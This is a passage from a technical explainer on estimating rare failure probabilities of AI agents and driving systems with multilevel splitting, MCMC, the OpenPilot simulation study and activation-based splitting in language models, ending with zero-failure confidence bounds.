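A later version of Go-Explore, in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), can train a policy to play its way back to an earlier situation, without snapshots or exact replay. The policy's target is a cell, a group of similar states, such as all those with the character in the same small square of the same room and holding the same keys. The policy follows the cells of a recorded route, and the program also counts a target as reached if the policy arrives at any of the next nine cells on the route.

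Ecoffet and colleagues consider it "exceedingly difficult and practically unnecessary" to reach one particular state exactly. That is reasonable for exploration, and their method far exceeded the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge. For splitting, however, a clone needs either its parent's exact state or one drawn from the right distribution, and a cell can contain very different states. In their robot experiment, which restored snapshots, a cell recorded the gripper's position only to within half a metre, and whether the gripper was touching or holding the object, so a can held firmly and a can about to slip could belong to the same cell.

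The route to a cell also affects which states within it are common. Suppose a driving agent comes within two metres of another car at low speed in 90% of its crossings and at high speed in the other 10%. It reaches the next level with probability 0.001 from slow crossings and 0.2 from fast ones, so the true factor is about 0.021. A policy trained to reach the two-metre gap reliably might learn to approach slowly every time. The estimated factor would then be 0.001, about 21 times too low, even though every clone started at the right distance.

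When the program in the first Go-Explore paper finds a better route from A to B, it doesn't insert that route into an old path that continued from B to C, because the continuation may no longer reach C. Ecoffet and colleagues also note that no sequence of actions in poker reliably leads to a hand with two aces. A tester who controls the shuffle can deal the same hand again by replaying its seed. Otherwise, the tester has to keep dealing until two aces come up, which takes 221 deals on average with two-card hands.

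## Estimates when only whole episodes can be run

A tester who can't save an episode or replay part of it may still be able to choose its conditions before it starts. The tester can then apply splitting to the conditions by keeping those that led closest to failure, changing them slightly, and running whole new episodes with them.

### Levels on the inputs

The conditions form a vector x, a list of numbers such as the amount of rain, the height of the sun and the speed of each car. The simulator and the agent turn x into an episode, and f(x) is the highest value the level function reaches in that episode. If x comes from a distribution that describes ordinary use, p is the probability that f(x) reaches the failure level. The product formula stays the same, except that pₖ is now the probability that f(x) passes level k given that it passes level k − 1. The simulator only has to report one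 number at the end of each episode.

A clone that continues from a level crossing has already passed that level. An episode with new conditions starts from the beginning and may fall short, so the tester has to check each one. Engineers know the resulting method as subset simulation, and a close relative is called generalised splitting. It works as follows:

1. Draw N vectors from the ordinary distribution, run an episode for each, and record the scores.
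2. Take the next level, which the tester has either fixed in advance or now sets so that a chosen share of the vectors, such as a tenth, lies above it. Multiply the estimate by the share above the level.
3. Discard the vectors below the level and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N again.
4. Change each copy several times. For each change, propose a slightly different vector and run its episode. Accept the new vector if its score is above the level, and otherwise keep the old vector with its old score.
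5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level is failure itself.

### Changing a vector without changing the distribution

Step 4 is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a long series of random changes that leave a chosen distribution as it was. Let η(x) be the ordinary probability density of x, and K(x, x′) the density of a move from x to x′. It is enough that

η(x)K(x, x′) = η(x′)K(x′, x).

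In a large population with distribution η, as many vectors then move from x to x′ as from x′ to x. Rejecting every move that ends below the level preserves this balance among the vectors above it. So copies that have the right conditional distribution before a change still have it afterwards.

Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, gives two ways to propose such changes. If the components of x are independent standard normal numbers, the tester can use

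x′ = (x + σW)/√(1 + σ²),

where W is a new vector of standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the change. The division keeps the variance at 1. For other distributions, the tester proposes x′ = x + σW and accepts it with probability η(x′)/η(x), or always if that ratio exceeds 1, provided that the score is above the level. Without the ratio, the vectors would drift. Wind speeds, for example, could wander up to values that almost never occur, and the tester would count the resulting crashes as if they were ordinary.

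A copy still resembles its parent after a single change, so Walter attempts 20 changes per copy, with σ = 0.3. Even if all 20 succeed, each component still has a correlation of 0.42 with its starting value.

Every change takes a whole episode, which makes this method much more expensive than copying in mid-episode. Suppose the tester replaces one vector at a time and makes T changes for each replacement. With L = −ln(p), bringing N vectors to failure takes about NL replacements, so the total is N(1 + TL) episodes. If the changes made each new vector independent of its parent, the relative variance would be L/N. Crude Monte Carlo with the same number of episodes has a variance larger by the factor

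1/(pL(1 + TL)).

| Probability of failure | Gain with T = 20 | Gain with T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 106 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38 | 694 |
| 1 in a million | 261 | 4,886 |

With 20 changes per replacement, the method therefore only pays for failures rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

Replacing one vector at a time also leaves most of a computer cluster idle. To avoid this, Walter gives each processor its own group of at least ten vectors and adds up the replacements at the end. The estimate has the same formula as in AMS, with N as the total number of vectors in all the groups.

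### OpenPilot in CARLA, 2019

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied whole-episode splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for highways. More than 4,500 vehicles had it at the time. Branching mid-episode would have been difficult because OpenPilot consists of several programs that exchange messages, and because the CARLA simulator can't restore a full state.

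OpenPilot was not built to run in a simulator. Its programs read the time from a real-time clock and handled messages in an order that could vary between runs. The researchers replaced that clock with the simulator's and forced the control programs to run one after another. They did this to make episodes more repeatable, but don't report how often the same x gave the same score. The simulated car also lacked the radar that most OpenPilot vehicles had, so it may have crashed where a real one would have braked.

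Each episode put six cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and lasted at most ten seconds. The vector x had 426 components:

- four described the weather;
- 18 described the starting positions and speeds of the six cars;
- 404 were weights in a neural network that imitated human drivers and controlled the other five cars.

The score was the shortest time to collision during the episode. Time to collision is the time until two cars would touch if both kept their current velocities. Lower scores are more dangerous here, so the levels go down instead of up. Failure meant a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, so some very near misses counted as failures.

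They ran adaptive splitting seven times, with 450 initial vectors each time, and gave crude Monte Carlo the same number of simulations. They used about 160,000 further crude simulations as a reference. OpenPilot failed in about 1 of 10,000 simulations, or once in 1,250 miles at the cars' average speed. This historical figure comes from one stretch of simulated road and a system without radar, so it is weak evidence about OpenPilot today.

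The reference contains only about 16 failures, so its relative error is about 25%. It would reveal an estimate wrong by a factor of two, but not one wrong by a fifth.

For failures below 0.1 seconds, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten. For events more common than 1 in 1,000, crude Monte Carlo was more efficient. Both results roughly match the formula above for 10 to 20 episodes per replacement. Norden and colleagues don't state how many changes they made per copy, so part of the loss could also be explained by slow mixing, meaning copies that stay too similar to their parents.

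The vectors that failed were more useful than the splitting estimate itself. The researchers fitted a probability model to them and used it for importance sampling. Even counting the simulations used for splitting, the variance was about 100 times lower than with crude Monte Carlo. However, the fitted model will rarely produce a kind of failure that splitting missed, and the omission may not show up in the measured variance.

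The failing vectors also showed the conditions in which OpenPilot crashed. They formed four groups, combining either low sun or rain with either a small or a large difference in speed between the cars. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car in front. The planning program made too little allowance for this uncertainty. It relied on the average position estimate, which had shifted forwards, and accelerated into the other car.

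### Whether the estimate is unbiased

Norden and colleagues describe adaptive splitting as unbiased and cite *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case*. The proof in that paper assumes that the tester can draw new, independent vectors from the exact distribution above each level, which the paper calls "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint". It adds that MCMC changes introduce a bias that disappears only as the number of changes per copy goes to infinity. The proof therefore doesn't cover the OpenPilot estimates.

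If the tester fixes the levels in advance, the estimate is unbiased with any number of changes. *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting* (Botev and L'Ecuyer, 2019) describes a version that starts from a single vector. If the vector passes the first level, the tester makes s changes in a row and keeps each of the s results that passes the next level. The tester then does the same with every vector kept. With m levels, the estimate is the number of vectors that fail divided by sᵐ⁻¹, averaged over many repetitions, including those in which none fail.

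The average is right because the changes preserve the distribution above each level. In any region above the first level, the expected number of starting vectors equals the region's ordinary probability. Each of the s changes leaves that expected number the same, so the s results together contain s times as many on average. Dropping the vectors below the next level doesn't affect the rest. The same argument applies at each level, so after m levels the expected number of failures is sᵐ⁻¹p.

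This argument holds however far a change moves a vector. If the tester rejected every change, the average would still be correct, but the copies would add no information. The same holds for the version with N vectors and fixed levels. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) classes fixed splitting as sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods whose estimates of such probabilities are always unbiased.

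The argument fails for adaptive levels because the tester chooses each level after seeing the scores of the vectors about to be copied. This is harmless in mid-episode splitting, where a clone gets a completely new ending after the crossing, but a slightly changed vector still resembles the parent whose score helped set the level.

| What the tester copies | Levels | New samples | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
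| Conditions | Fixed | MCMC changes | Unbiased |
| Conditions | Adaptive | Exact independent draws | Unbiased |
| Conditions | Adaptive | MCMC changes | Biased, but correct in the limit of many vectors |
| Runs in mid-episode | Adaptive | New endings from a correct restore | Unbiased, as Bréhier and colleagues proved |

The bias is probably small in a large run. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader prove that, under mild conditions, the error of the adaptive estimate centres on zero as N grows, with the same variance as with perfectly placed fixed levels. The bias therefore shrinks faster than the random error. Averaging many small runs is riskier because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

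A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the levels in an adaptive pilot run, then fixing them and starting again with new vectors. Botev and L'Ecuyer also suggest pilot runs for this purpose. Norden and colleagues could have used one of their seven runs to set the levels for the other six.

An unbiased estimate can still be misleading if small changes to the vectors can't reach every kind of failure. Suppose one kind occurs only within a region containing 1 in 5,000 vectors, and no small change leads into that region from outside. A sample of 450 initial vectors then misses the region 91% of the time, so most estimates would be too low. Glasserman and colleagues call this apparent bias.

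### Seeds have no neighbours

Some simulators accept only an integer seed, which determines the whole episode. A good random generator is designed to give unrelated sequences for different seeds, so even neighbouring seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated episodes. The tester therefore cannot make a small change to an episode.

Proposing a new random seed is still valid MCMC, but the new episode has only the same probability of passing the level as any other episode. In the earlier six-stage example, this probability is 1 in 1,000 at the third level and 1 in 100,000 at the fifth. With 20 proposals per copy, only about 2% of the copies would change at the third level, and 0.02% at the fifth. The rest would stay identical to their parents, and splitting would do no better than crude Monte Carlo.

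A tester who can modify the simulator can replace its random number generator with a list of numbers and make that list the vector x. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, the tester can change x by adding small random amounts and wrapping around at the ends. The program should look up each number by its time step and purpose, so that an extra draw doesn't shift all the later ones.

If the simulator takes a separate seed for each step, the tester can redraw one seed and keep the others. This preserves the distribution because the seeds are independent, but it changes that step completely. (Keeping the seeds up to a level crossing and redrawing all the later ones is splitting by replay.)

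### Long episodes

The OpenPilot vector has 426 components however long the episode lasts, because the other drivers' behaviour depends on fixed weights. If each of the five cars instead used two random numbers per step at 20 steps per second, a ten-second episode would need 2,000 numbers and an hour-long one would need 720,000.

A change that seems small in each component can be very large in so many dimensions. With independent standard normal components and proposals of the form x + σW, the average acceptance probability before the level check is

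2Φ(−σ√d/2),

where d is the number of components and Φ is the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.3 this is 64% with ten components but only 0.2% with 426. The tester can compute the ratio η(x′)/η(x) before running an episode, so these rejections take no simulation time, but the vectors hardly move. To get back to 64%, the tester has to reduce σ to about 0.046, and then needs many more changes before a copy differs much from its parent.

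Walter's formula for normally distributed numbers avoids this kind of rejection because it preserves the distribution by itself, but it doesn't help with the level check. If a long episode is chaotic, a tiny early change makes the new episode almost unrelated to the old one, as if the tester had picked a new seed.

Language-model agents have a similar problem. A tester could include in x the random number used to sample each token, but replacing one early token may lead the agent to act differently from then on, and a long task involves many thousands of tokens.

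It's often more practical to limit x to the conditions that matter most, such as the weather and traffic or the wording of the task. All the other random numbers then become noise, so the same x can give different scores.

### Scores that vary from run to run

The score is f(x, u), where u is noise that may come from the agent's sampling, the simulator's random disturbances or the timing of messages. The tester doesn't need to see or control u. Norden and colleagues suggest allowing a random score for agents that don't always behave the same way, but they don't work out the consequences for splitting.

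MCMC can treat x and u together as one longer vector. (Botev and L'Ecuyer use a similar device for another purpose, when they attach a uniform random number to x.) Each proposed change moves x to a nearby x′, and the new episode brings its own noise u′. If the noise has density ν, the condition on the changes becomes

η(x)ν(u) × K(x, x′)ν(u′) = η(x′)ν(u′) × K(x′, x)ν(u).

Both sides contain ν(u)ν(u′), so the equation holds whenever the original condition holds for x alone. Therefore, if the noise is independent from episode to episode and always has the same distribution, the method remains valid for noisy scores and the results on fixed and adaptive levels still hold.

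The tester must keep each run's recorded score, which belongs to the pair (x, u) and not to x alone. If the tester rejects a change, the old score stays. Running the survivors again and dropping those that passed the level by luck biases the estimate.

For example, suppose that 1% of conditions are hard, and that the agent passes the level in 50% of episodes in hard conditions and 2% elsewhere. An episode that passes the level then fails with probability 0.2 in hard conditions and 0.01 elsewhere. Hard conditions make up 20% of the episodes that pass, so the true factor for the last stage is 0.048. If the tester reruns every episode that passed, keeps only those that pass again and uses their new scores, hard conditions make up 86% of the remaining episodes. The estimated factor is then 0.174, which is 3.6 times too high.

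Noise makes splitting less efficient because each proposed change to x also redraws all the noise. If failure depends only on the agent's random choices and not on x, a proposed change passes a level exactly as often as a new episode does, so splitting has no advantage over crude Monte Carlo.

Most cases lie in between. If dangerous conditions occur in one of every 1,000 episodes, and the agent fails in one of every 1,000 episodes under those conditions and never elsewhere, p is one in a million. Splitting over x can lead the tester to the dangerous conditions, but it still takes about 1,000 episodes under those conditions to see one failure. Even with a perfect search, the saving can't be much more than a factor of 1,000, and the computation needed for the changes reduces it further.

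### Splitting in a language model's activations

Text has the same problem as seeds, because replacing one word is not always a small change. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by changing the model's internal numbers instead. They published the method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026).

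The researchers study a model that takes a sequence of random tokens and always outputs the token with the highest score. They want to know how often it outputs one particular token, when the probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Just before it scores the tokens, the model summarises the text in 512 numbers, its final activations, which serve as x. The level function is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target token when this difference is above zero.

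The researchers collect activations from ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and run adaptive splitting on that distribution. They use the slope of the fitted density to guide each change, which keeps the activations close to typical ones. Each change requires running only the last step of the model's calculation, so it takes far less computation than a whole episode.

The researchers tested GA-AMLS on models with one, two and four layers, using reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each input distribution. Two methods that searched for suitable text often found none and gave an estimate of zero. The best competing method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recombines parts of observed activations and tends to overestimate the smallest probabilities. GA-AMLS did better than this method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well or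 better on the two-layer model, when the researchers penalised over- and underestimates about equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when they penalised underestimates heavily.

For safety testing, where underestimates are worse than overestimates, the second comparison may be more relevant. GA-AMLS's estimates also varied more from token to token than the rival method's. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs give only about four hits, with a relative error of 48%.

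GA-AMLS estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, which differs from the distribution of real activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the tails of the fitted distribution rather than to slow mixing, so more computing time would not have corrected them. The method may also count activations that no text can produce. It estimates the probability of a single token after random input, and no one has shown that it works for an agent's failures over many steps or for larger models.

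### Counting episodes that didn't fail

If testers can only start episodes and observe them, they can use only crude Monte Carlo. This method can still give an upper limit on the failure probability, even if no episode fails.

The probability of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. After n episodes without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. If none of the 160,000 reference simulations of OpenPilot had failed, for example, the bound would have been about 1 in 53,000.

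The bound applies only to the agent, settings and distribution of conditions used in the test. It also requires independent episodes. If the tester fixes the seed or repeats a small set of scenarios, n can be much larger than the number of independent trials. When a splitting run returns zero, only its N initial episodes count towards n, because only they are independent draws from ordinary use. If N is 1,000 and none of those episodes fails, the bound is 0.003, however many copies the tester ran afterwards.

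The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two. The bound doesn't hold if the tester starts again after a failure and reports only the run without one. If p is exactly one in a million, 3 million episodes have a 5% chance of producing no failures, so a tester who kept repeating the test would have a better than even chance of getting a run without a failure within 14 attempts.

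To show that the agent's failure probability is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million episodes without a single failure, which takes 35 days on one computer at one second per episode. The agent also has to be considerably safer than this bound for the test to succeed reliably. If its true failure probability is one in ten million, there is a 74% chance that three million episodes will pass without a failure.
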